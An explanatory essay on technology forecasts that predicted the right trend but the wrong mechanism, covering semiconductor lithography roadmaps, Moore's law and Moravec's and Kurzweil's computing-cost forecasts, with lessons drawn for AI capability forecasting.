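# Technology Forecasts That Got the Trend Right and the Mechanism Wrong, and What They Teach AI Forecasters

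## What does it mean to be right about a trend and wrong about its mechanism?

In 2001 several hundred engineers drew up the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its chapter on printing chips, *Lithography* (2001), forecast that the lines on memory chips would become about six times finer by 2016 and that manufacturers would have to give up optical printing to make them. The lines shrank almost on schedule, but manufacturers kept printing them optically.

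Technology forecasting means predicting when a technology will appear, how well it will perform or how fast it will spread. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to the military, and companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* lists four families of method: expert judgement, extrapolation from past data, models, and scenarios. Forecasters often combine them. For example, they might extrapolate a number from a past trend and ask experts how industry will reach it, so the forecast can be right about the number even if the experts are wrong about how industry gets there.

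### Quantities, mechanisms and curves

The *headline quantity* of a forecast is the measurable thing it predicts. In the chip case it is half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated lines on a chip and a standard measure of how finely a manufacturer prints. The *mechanism* is the technology or process the forecaster expects to produce the headline quantity. The engineers of 2001 expected the mechanism to be one of several successors to optical printing, such as electron beams or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose wavelength is so short that the machines need mirrors instead of lenses.

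*Trend extrapolation* means continuing the past growth rate of a quantity, with no claim about its cause. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks one such quantity, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that the forecast was raised to 24 because growth might recently have sped up. The calculation includes nothing about why models improve. By early March METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra judged the forecast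 much too low.

A *doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity starts at Q₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T).

The doubling time T depends on which years one measures. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole record, which begins in 2019, and about 131 days from 2023 onward. Over one year, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 and the faster one by almost 7, so two people who extrapolate the trend from different start years can reach forecasts that differ by about a factor of two.

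Steady doubling cannot go on for ever, and many technologies follow an *S-curve*: growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which a quantity Q approaches a ceiling K and its percentage growth rate at any moment is

r × (1 − Q/K),

where r is the rate at the very start. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90%, and it has to climb halfway up before the rate halves. The early part of an S-curve therefore looks just like steady doubling, a point that the entry on technological forecasting at the discussion forum LessWrong makes against anyone who extrapolates with confidence. Fitting an S-curve to early data does not help much. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the organisation explains that it does not fit one to its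 own measurements, partly because it sees no slowdown yet and partly because tiny differences in early data produce wildly different ceilings.

The data points alone may give little warning of a limit. To anticipate one, a forecaster needs some idea of what drives the trend. According to the National Academies' survey, extrapolation works less well once the driving forces change. Since a trend can continue without the expected mechanism, the main reason to care about mechanisms is that they help forecasters anticipate limits.

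### Four combinations

A forecast that names both a quantity and a mechanism can be right or wrong about each.

| | Mechanism right | Mechanism wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity right** | Chipmakers chose 193 nm light for the 90 nm memory chips due in 2004, as planned | Memory chips neared 22 nm around 2016 without the "necessary" move away from optical printing |
| **Quantity wrong** | Computer memory grew as Alan Turing hoped, but machines did not converse like people by 2000 | Processors did not reach 28.8 GHz by 2016, and transistor gates did not shrink to 9 nm |

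Plans often work, as one did for 90-nanometre chips. The 2001 roadmap listed 193-nanometre light with phase-shifting masks, stencils that sharpen the image through interference, as an option for that generation. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Will new technical solutions help lithographers in the future?* (2004), the industry settled on this option.

For the later chips, the 2001 forecast was a memory half-pitch of 22 nanometres in 2016. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) gives 24 nanometres for 2015 and projects 22 for 2017. Manufacturers made these chips with the same 193-nanometre light and "double patterning", a set of techniques that produces two lines where a single exposure would produce one.

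Turing's forecast went wrong in the opposite way. In 1950 he predicted that by 2000 machines would pass for human in a fair share of five-minute conversations, and he thought memory capacity would be the main obstacle. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* observed that by 2012 machines had enough memory but still could not hold such conversations. Chatbots now can. The verdict on a forecast can depend heavily on when it is judged, since a judge in 2012 would have called Turing's wrong and a judge today would call it late.

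The processor forecast got both the trend and the mechanism wrong. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) tied clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, directly to the speed of individual transistors, and forecast that their gates, the parts that switch the current, would be only 9 nanometres long by 2016. ITRS (2013) put the clock at 5.5 GHz in 2013, and *Lithography* (2020), from the ITRS's successor, the IRDS, still listed 20-nanometre gates for 2018. The same group of experts thus made forecasts in the same year that fall into three of the four cells, so a reputation for accuracy may depend on which forecasts people remember.

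### Three tests for each case

Famous forecasts tend to improve in the retelling. Three questions help to check them:

1. Did the forecaster state the quantity and the date in advance?
2. Was the mechanism required, or only illustrative?
3. Did the mechanism fail, arrive late, or arrive and matter little?

Many well-known predictions are too vague to score precisely. The computer scientist Alan Kay predicted in the 1970s that personal computers would revolutionise computing, and the *Communications of the ACM* essay scores this as correct but 20 years late. Since "revolutionise" sets no measurable threshold, another critic could defend a different number of years. Researchers at MIT forecast in the 1960s that computer utilities, forerunners of the cloud, would be common by the 1980s. That forecast has a date but doesn't define "common". The chip roadmap is much stricter, defining the start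 of production for a given generation as the point when two companies each make 10,000 parts a month.

Even a strict number may be partly a goal, however. The roadmap presented its figures "in the spirit of a challenge", to show what the industry had to develop to stay on trend. It marked in red the targets that nobody knew how to meet with a manufacturable solution, and warned readers not to treat every figure as certain. When an industry publishes a target and then spends heavily to meet it, success is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast by an outside observer would be.

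The second question is whether the forecaster's argument depends on the mechanism. A mechanism is *required* if, by the forecaster's own argument, the trend would stop without it. It is *illustrative* if the forecaster names it only as an example of how the trend might continue. When the trend continues but the mechanism never appears, part of the argument is refuted if the mechanism was required, but very little is refuted if it was illustrative.

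The same document can offer some mechanisms as examples and call others necessary. The 2001 executive summary describes its potential solutions as "illustrative examples" and disclaims any endorsement of them, so the failure of electron projection, taken alone, is weak evidence against the forecasters. The lithography chapter, however, describes the move to non-optical printing as "necessary" for continued adherence to Moore's law (the regular doubling of components per chip), and the optical chips of 2015 contradict that claim. Judging a forecast fairly requires finding the claim the forecaster committed to, which may not be the one people quote.

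A technology named in a forecast may fail, arrive late, or work without ever being widely used. Printing with 157-nanometre light failed, and ITRS's *Lithography* (2013) ruled it out for lack of a suitable immersion fluid or lens material. The engineers of 2001 thought FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin, might enter manufacturing by about 2007, but they did so in 2012. EUV came later still, and the 2020 roadmap notes that manufacturers were "finally" using it in high volume. Writing chips directly with an electron beam, without a mask, already served small niches in 2001, but by 2020 the IRDS contributors knew of no remaining effort to build such tools for mass production. The nanotube circuits that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected to succeed silicon work in laboratories but have not made computing cheaper.

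Forecasters can learn different things from a mechanism that arrives late and one that fails. Those who named EUV chose a workable technology but underestimated how long engineers would need to develop it. Those who named 157-nanometre light chose a technology that failed for lack of suitable materials. In both cases, something else had to sustain the trend.

### Turning a miss into years

People usually report a forecasting miss as a ratio: the real figure was half the forecast, or an eighth. Ratios are hard to compare between a quantity that doubles every few months and one that doubles every decade. It helps to ask how far behind schedule the world was. For a steadily growing quantity the answer is

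lag = log₂(forecast / actual) × doubling time.

The logarithm gives the number of missing doublings, and multiplying by the doubling time converts that number into years. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every two years and reach 800 in 2020, but it reaches only 100. The shortfall is eightfold, or three doublings, which at two years each is a lag of six years. This matches the forecast line, which passed through 100 in 2014.

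For quantities that improve by shrinking, such as half-pitch, the ratio has to be inverted. The 2001 roadmap forecast a half-pitch of 32 nanometres for both memory and logic chips in 2013, with half-pitch halving about every six years. The 2013 edition gave 28 nanometres for memory and 40 for logic, so memory was about a year early and logic about two years late.

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but the growth rate in real forecasts often changes over time. The original forecast put clock speed at 19.3 GHz in 2013, 3.5 times the 5.5 GHz in the later edition. With the forecast's average doubling time of about 3.4 years, the formula gives a lag of roughly six years. But the original table reached 5.5 GHz between 2005 and 2006, so the true lag is more than seven years. When a forecaster has published yearly figures, it is better to read the lag from the table.

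The lag also doesn't show how long the quantity will take to reach the forecast value. In the eightfold example, if the quantity doubles every four years instead of two, it will need another twelve years to reach 800, and by then the forecast line will be far above it. If growth has stopped, the quantity will never reach 800.

When a trend is fast, a forecast can be wrong by a large ratio but only a few months off. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, a horizon half as long as forecast is little more than four months late. Measurement error alone could account for a delay that long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to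 about five months of progress. The problem may be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Lags also correct for the way long-run technology charts make large errors look small. These charts normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same amount. A quantity that doubles every two years for a century doubles fifty times, growing by a factor of about 10¹⁵, or fifteen *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). On a chart 15 centimetres tall, an eightfold shortfall would put the final point 9 millimetres below the line, which most readers would call a good fit. But with the same shortfall, someone who used the line to plan ten years ahead would get a fourfold improvement instead of the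 32-fold one they expected, because three of the five doublings never came. A chart can therefore be accurate over a century but of little use for planning a decade ahead, which is the timescale of most decisions.

AI forecasters now work from both trends and mechanisms. Cotra extrapolated a trend, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecast of superhuman AI researchers forward to 2027 because of evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. If trends in other fields have often continued even when forecasters were wrong about what would sustain them, perhaps the trend deserves more trust than the proposed mechanism. The cases that follow bear on how much more trust it deserves and whether AI resembles the technologies in which this happened.

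## Why did chips keep shrinking when the planned technologies failed?

Moore's law began as a ten-year forecast. In 1965 the chemist Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) worked out how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost of each one. Using fewer left each component with a larger share of the packaging cost, while using more made too many chips faulty. The best number was about 50 and had roughly doubled every year, so Moore extended the trend to 1975 and predicted 65,000.

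He also described how manufacturers would get there. With the precision they already had, they could place components two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. They wouldn't need electron beams, because optical printing, which uses light to copy a pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, would be enough. The remaining work was engineering to produce fewer faulty chips.

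The component count came out fairly close to the forecast, and manufacturers did stay with optical printing. But their chips were much smaller than a quarter of a square inch, because they had packed the components more tightly than Moore had assumed. He later expected even the largest chips of 1980 to cover only about 0.09 square inches.

### Moore's arithmetic of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) tried to establish where the growth in components per chip had come from. He started from a single transistor in 1959 and assumed sixteen annual doublings, a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000. Chips had grown about 20-fold in area. Manufacturers had also narrowed the lines from about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and Moore estimated that finer lines had increased density 32-fold over the whole period. Together these account for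 a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface, for example by using less space for the barriers between components.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
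| Total | about 65,000 | 16.0 |

The right-hand column converts each factor into doublings, which can be added, so it shows each source's share of the growth. Cleverness had contributed more than either of the others, and Moore believed little more could be gained from it. The other two account for 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded the share of cleverness up to half, which leaves eight doublings in 16 years, so he forecast that the component count would soon double every two years instead of every year.

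The rounding made the forecast slightly worse. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) conceded that larger chips and finer lines had supplied about 60% of the progress, and that a line drawn from the unrounded figures would have matched the next twenty years very closely. A rough check supports him. The biggest memory chip due in 1995 held 64 million bits, with at least one transistor for each. Reaching that number from 32,000 components in 1975 took 11 doublings in 20 years, or one every 1.8 years.

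The figure for cleverness is the least certain of the three because Moore did not measure it. He calculated it by dividing the total by the other two factors, so any error in the total carries over to it. His total of 65,000 components was too high. It was the number that annual doubling called for, but the actual chip at the end of his curve had 16,384 bits, which Moore counted as about 32,000 components. Using that count, cleverness contributed a factor of about 50, or 5.7 doublings. It was still the largest source of growth, and the case for a slowdown still holds.

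The lower count of 32,000 components is one doubling short of the 65,000 that Moore forecast in 1965, so his forecast was off by about a year. That is a good result for a prediction of thousandfold growth from a handful of data points, and Moore said he had never expected much precision. Mollick (2006), who is sceptical of the praise for Moore's law as a guide for companies, points out that Moore had to change the rate after only ten years.

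### The memory chips that never came

The chip that nearly met the 1965 forecast was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory. A CCD stores information as small packets of electric charge and moves them along a row of electrodes. The components inside the array need no separate contacts, so the electrodes can sit as close together as the printing allows. Moore concluded that designers had almost no wasted space left to remove, and he thought better packing might add another factor of four at most.

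By this reasoning, growth should have slowed almost at once. But Moore allowed about five years for the slowdown because he knew Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory nearly ready and a 256-kilobit one in development. These would have kept the count doubling every year for a while longer.

Neither went on sale. Packaging materials contain traces of radioactivity, and a single alpha particle from the package could release enough charge in the silicon to wipe out several bits. These errors were random and could not be reproduced. They affected ordinary memory chips too, but CCDs were especially sensitive, which is also why they make good camera sensors. Moore told the engineer Carver Mead, at a public event transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), that the problem "just killed" CCDs as memories, although it made them useful for studying the errors in other chips.

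The slowdown therefore came immediately. Five more years of annual doubling would have multiplied the component count by 32, whereas doubling every two years multiplies it by less than 6. The difference is two and a half doublings, or five years at the slower rate. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) attributed the mistake to inside information: "I knew too much." He got the rate nearly right from a general analysis of where growth came from, but misjudged the date of the slowdown because he relied on his detailed knowledge of the next products.

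When CCD memory failed, the trend did slow. By Moore's own figures, larger chips and finer lines could not sustain annual doubling by themselves. The extra years of annual doubling therefore depended on CCDs, and no other technology was ready to replace them.

Moore wrote in 1975 that work on electron-beam and X-ray printing suggested chipmakers would have the resolution they needed to print finer lines. Electrons and X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than visible light, so they can in principle draw finer patterns. Twenty years later he found that line widths had stayed almost exactly on their original trend, but manufacturers were still printing with light.

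### How experts kept finding the limit of optical printing

Moore was far from alone in looking beyond light. Rebecca Henderson of MIT interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every project to develop a chip-printing machine between 1962 and 1986. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been confidently predicting the end of optical printing since 1977. They based their predictions on a standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

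smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA.

λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers and is higher for larger lenses. The constant k₁ covers everything else, including the light-sensitive coating (the "resist") and how well the factory controls its process. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1 and thought lenses could not go much beyond an NA of 0.167. With the 436-nanometre light then in use, the formula gives a smallest feature of 2.6 micrometres. The experts doubted that optical machines could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres, at which the formula gives 1.44 micrometres. They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

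The supposed ceiling on lenses came partly from a second formula. A larger lens has a smaller depth of focus, which is the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA².

Henderson gives k₂ as 0.5. Around 1980 chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature, because their wafers were not perfectly flat or perfectly positioned. Setting one expression equal to three times the other gives

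k₂ × λ / NA² = 3 × k₁ × λ / NA, so NA = k₂ / (3 × k₁) = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.17.

The wavelength cancels out. The apparent optical limit depended on how much focusing error a factory could tolerate, and factories improved. By the early 1990s the best factories could work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size, which raised the permissible NA to 0.5 and lowered the limit at 240 nanometres to 0.48 micrometres.

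The other assumptions failed too. Most machines of the 1970s used mirrors, and mirror systems are hard to build with an NA above 0.167. From 1978, manufacturers introduced machines with glass lenses, which could reach higher NAs. Experts considered lens-making a mature science until the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon entered the market in the early 1980s and made a series of breakthroughs. Better resists and process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories.

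Each improvement in optical printing also raised the standard that any replacement had to meet. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 such a machine had to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. Masks were a particular problem because an X-ray mask is fragile and has to be the same size as the final pattern. An optical mask is sturdier and can be about five times the size of the pattern, since the machine shrinks the image. Powerful X-ray sources were also extremely expensive, and X-ray printing had still not replaced optical printing after IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on it.

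Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design led engineers to treat the current capabilities of lenses, resists and customers as fixed. They put those values into a correct formula and mistook the result for a physical limit. This explanation fits her evidence well. But she chose a technology already known for lasting longer than predicted, so her study cannot show how often such predictions are wrong in general.

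The predictions current when she wrote also failed. Experts in 1994 put the limit of optical printing at about 0.2 micrometres and implied that the most advanced chips would stop using it within three or four years. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 micrometres, although he acknowledged that "some of us said this about the one micron level."

### The 2001 roadmap against the record

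Six years later, ITRS forecast half-pitches of 65 nanometres in 2007, 45 in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016. It described the 45-nanometre (0.045-micrometre) generation and everything after it as "beyond the capabilities of optical lithography". It expected that the industry would need to move from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light to keep optical printing going until then. The main candidates after that were EUV and electron projection, which sends a broad beam of electrons through a mask. ITRS also planned for wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, to grow from 300 to 450 millimetres across by 2013.

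The table compares the forecast with later figures for DRAM (a computer's working memory) and for the wiring of logic chips such as processors.

| Year | Half-pitch forecast in 2001 (nm) | Later figure, DRAM (nm) | Later figure, logic (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2013 | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| 2016 | 22 | 18 | 26 |

The 2010 figures are the roadmap's own estimates for that year, as presented in Allan (2010), and the 2013 figures come from that year's edition of the roadmap. The 2016 figures come from measurements of real products. Choe (2017) took apart a Samsung memory chip and found a smallest half-pitch of 18 nanometres. Samsung (2016) says mass production of the chip began in April 2016. The logic figure for 2016 is half the 52-nanometre wiring pitch that SemiAccurate gives for Intel's "14 nm" chips.

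The forecasts for the early years can also be checked between their dates. Steady shrinkage from 65 nanometres in 2007 to 45 in 2010 would give about 51 in 2009. *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) reproduces the 2009 edition of the roadmap, which puts DRAM at 52 nanometres in that year.

At the forecast pace of one halving every six years, the Samsung chip was a little under two years early, and Intel's wiring was about a year and a half late. The memory figure somewhat overstates progress, because it describes the finest pattern on one leading company's chip, while the roadmap's dates were based on when a second company reached volume production. That helps explain why the ITRS itself gave a coarser 24 nanometres for 2015. Even so, a forecast made fifteen years ahead was off by only about two years in either direction, whereas clock speeds fell much further behind the forecast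 made for them in the same year.

Product names can make the record look better than it was. Intel's "22 nm" processors went into production in 2012. WikiChip's *22 nm lithography process* explains that "22 nm" is a commercial name, not a measurement of half-pitch. The wiring on those chips had a pitch of 80 nanometres, so its half-pitch was 40. Reading the name as a half-pitch would make Intel seem four years ahead of the roadmap.

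Logic chips also show that a shorter-range forecast is not always more accurate. In 2011 the roadmap predicted a logic half-pitch of 27 nanometres for 2013, only two years ahead. The actual figure was 40, so the twelve-year-old forecast of 32 was closer. SemiAccurate notes that 80 nanometres (a half-pitch of 40) was the finest pitch manufacturers could print in one pass, and that a finer pitch meant more steps, more time and more faulty chips. According to ITRS (2013), narrow copper wires were also becoming too resistive and hard to make, and restrictive layout rules reduced the benefit designers got from new generations. The 2011 roadmap had extended a recent run of two-year generations just as chipmakers were moving to a three-year cycle.

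### How water and repeated printing did the work

Manufacturers reached these half-pitches mostly with 193-nanometre light. The formula that experts used in the 1970s shows how. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. The NA cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, a number that describes how strongly a material bends light. For air it is almost exactly 1, so the finest possible half-pitch is

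0.25 × 193 / 1 ≈ 48 nanometres.

The 2001 forecast was therefore right that 193-nanometre light, used in the ordinary way, could not print 45-nanometre lines. Light of 157 nanometres would have lowered the theoretical limit to 39 nanometres. But it needed new lens materials and a new family of resists, and nobody had found an affordable film to keep dust off the masks.

Engineers filled the gap between lens and wafer with water instead. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at this wavelength, so the limit became

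0.25 × 193 / 1.44 ≈ 34 nanometres.

This technique, immersion lithography, improved resolution more than switching to 157-nanometre light would have, and it let the industry keep its existing lens glass and much of its resist chemistry. The industry could not use immersion with 157-nanometre light because it lacked a suitable liquid. The roadmap's 2001 chart of options did not include immersion.

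Real machines do not quite reach the theoretical limit. The best immersion lenses have an NA of 1.35, and in 2013 ITRS gave their practical limit as 40 nanometres for simple lines. This is still 36 times finer than the 1.44 micrometres that experts in 1977 considered the limit. In the formula, higher NA, with the help of water, accounts for a factor of about 8 in this improvement, and lower k₁ for about 3.6. Shorter wavelength, which the experts had thought was the only practical way forward, accounts for only about 1.2.

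To go below 40 nanometres, manufacturers printed or processed each layer more than once. They used two main methods:

1. **Two exposures.** The manufacturer prints and etches a set of widely spaced lines, then prints and etches a second set in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the limit of the machine, but the combined pattern is twice as dense. The second set has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres.
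2. **Self-aligned patterning.** The manufacturer prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Two narrow walls remain where each line used to be, so the density doubles without a second exposure. A further exposure then cuts the long walls into useful shapes.

Repeating the second method doubles the density again, so in principle a 40-nanometre pattern becomes a 20-nanometre one and then a 10-nanometre one. By 2013 makers of flash memory, which stores data without power, needed this repeated method, called quadruple patterning, to produce their simple, regular lines. The more complicated wiring of DRAM and logic chips usually required separate exposures, which cost more.

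None of this broke the optical limit, which applies to a single exposure. Manufacturers paid for extra steps instead. Flagello, a researcher at Nikon's US laboratory, also credits decades of work on computation. Flagello wrote of optical printing's long life that "Nobody predicted this" in a 2016 conference abstract, *Forecasting Optical Lithography*. Nikon sells optical printing machines, so Flagello had a reason to stress their success, but the roadmap's options in 2001 support the remark.

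People in the industry had learned to trust the target more than any particular way of reaching it. Neisser and Wurm, who worked at the chip research consortium SEMATECH, observed in 2012 that chipmakers usually beat the roadmap, even though many of its targets looked impossible. They described constant "uncertainty in how the industry will meet the roadmap" alongside confidence that it would. The industry was then due to choose a method for 22-nanometre DRAM and processors within months, and had not ruled out any option. This confidence was partly self-fulfilling, because suppliers used the roadmap to decide what to build.

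### What came late and what never came

EUV eventually arrived. Its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, one fourteenth of the earlier 193 nanometres, but almost every material absorbs EUV light, and for years engineers could not build a bright enough source. In 2013 a pilot machine was processing only two or three wafers an hour. Sources that developers had reported but not yet deployed would have raised this to about 43. In 2016 Flagello still saw many technical obstacles to volume production, but by 2020, according to the roadmap, manufacturers were using EUV in high volume. The 2001 plan called for EUV or an equivalent at 45 nanometres in 2010, so EUV was between six and ten years late.

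By then, EUV's role had changed. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) reports that advanced logic chips depend on EUV and that DRAM makers have begun to use it in volume, but that it will not replace multiple patterning. Manufacturers choose between the two for each layer. Memory makers could go without EUV for a long time. TechInsights found that the DRAM the US company Micron began producing in volume in 2021, the densest on the market, used immersion printing and no EUV.

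The other candidates did worse. Developers abandoned 157-nanometre light. X-ray printing, the favourite of the 1980s, had support in only one region of the world by 2001. The options in the 2013 roadmap included neither X-ray printing nor electron projection.

Larger wafers did not arrive on schedule either. In 2006 Moore still called 450 millimetres the next size, and ITRS (2013) treated it as a long-term matter, although the 2001 plan had set 2013 for its introduction. Flagello's account of advanced production in 2016 refers to 300-millimetre machines. This failure could not affect half-pitch, because a larger wafer holds more chips without making their lines finer. It mattered for cost because a 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one.

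Wafer size also shows that one trend can fail while a related one continues. In 1975 Moore observed that wafers had grown about as fast as chips, and he expected them to keep growing. A colleague later calculated that the trend implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. Wafers in the years after 2000 were about 12 inches across.

Half-pitch has since become a less useful guide to progress. Flash makers now stack their memory cells in layers, so they can use relatively coarse lines. DRAM makers have kept shrinking theirs, but more slowly. Samsung's 18-nanometre chip stored 0.189 gigabits per square millimetre in 2016, and a Micron chip stored 0.315 in 2021. At that pace, density doubles about every seven years. It would have doubled about every three if half-pitch had kept shrinking at the rate forecast for 2007 to 2016 and the layout had stayed the same. Choe attributes the slowdown partly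 to the difficulty of printing, but also to charge leaking out of the cells and signals becoming too weak to read reliably, problems that a better printing machine cannot solve by itself.

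## How good were Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts of cheap computing and human-level AI?

Denser chips mattered mostly because they made computing cheaper. *Price-performance* is how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both extrapolated it to estimate when a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost about $1,000. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec thought such a computer would need to perform 10¹⁴ operations per second and would reach that price in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil thought it would need 2×10¹⁶, or 200 times as many, and would reach that price around 2023. Computers at that price reached Moravec's figure on time but fell short of Kurzweil's by a factor of tens or hundreds, depending on how one counts.

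### Two estimates of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue analysed chess positions at a speed equivalent to about 3×10¹² instructions per second, one thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess. No independent evidence supports that fraction, so the check adds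 little support for the estimate.

Moravec's estimate of how many operations per second it takes to match a human brain had already changed twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he got 10¹² by counting switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. His timeline also changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the hardware in about ten years, but by the 1990s he expected it in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. Price data can show when $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations per second, but not whether a brain needs that many.

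Kurzweil counted connections between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2×10¹⁶.

Kurzweil argued that the exact figure hardly matters, since even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on how fast price-performance doubles. The 200-fold gap between his estimate and Moravec's shifts the date by seven years if the doubling time is 11 months, and by thirteen years if it is 20 months.

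The two men also extrapolated differently. Moravec noted that $1,000 bought a million instructions per second in 1990, and that computer performance seemed to be doubling every year by the late 1990s. From that starting point, yearly doubling would have reached 10¹⁴ in about 2017, so "the 2020s" left room for a slower pace. Kurzweil left no such room. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years to two and then to about one. He extended the acceleration as well as the growth. With C for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his published curve is

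log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The doubling time on this curve is 1.2 years in 2000 and only 0.9 years in 2023, when C reaches 2×10¹⁶.

### What $1,000 bought

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has estimated the price-performance of AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The estimate covers 24 types of chip and gives more weight to those that buyers spent more on. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, so Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. One operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations.

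In early 2023 a dollar (at 2025 prices) bought about 5.6×10¹¹ bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought

5.6×10¹¹ × 1,000 / 8 = 7×10¹³ eight-bit operations per second.

The figure passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ around the start of 2025, in the middle of the decade he had predicted, and was about 1.75×10¹⁴ by the end of that year.

Kurzweil's forecast was nearly 300 times the early-2023 figure, a gap of about eight doublings. Epoch AI estimates a recent doubling time of 1.7 years, which makes the lag about 14 years. Its uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years per doubling puts the lag between 11 and 19 years. However, Kurzweil's published curve passed the early-2023 figure of 7×10¹³ in early 2016, and by that measure the lag is only seven years.

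In early 2023, price-performance was seven years behind his schedule, and at the recent pace it would need another fourteen years to reach 2×10¹⁶. The two numbers differ because his curve climbs almost twice as fast as price-performance has actually grown. By the end of 2025, the curve was about 600 times higher than the real figure, and price-performance was more than eight years behind schedule.

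Judged by the peak speed of a graphics card, Kurzweil's forecast was on schedule in 2009. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second that year, which is roughly where the 2001 curve puts it. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, pointed out that a graphics card costing about $500 could by then reach a peak of 0.9 trillion, and that the rest of the computer would cost another $400 or $500. Over the next fourteen years, computing made about as much progress as he had expected in seven.

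### How the choice of units changes the verdict

Epoch AI's data cover data-centre chips, but both forecasters were thinking of personal computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, might be a fairer comparison. It came out in 2022 at a list price of $1,599, according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090* (2026). The table divides the card's peak speeds, taken from Wccftech, by that price.

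| Type of arithmetic | Operations per second per $1,000 | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 2×10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.2×10¹³ | half | 390 times lower |
| 16-bit | 1.0×10¹⁴ | equal | 190 times lower |
| 8-bit | 4.1×10¹⁴ | 4 times higher | 48 times lower |
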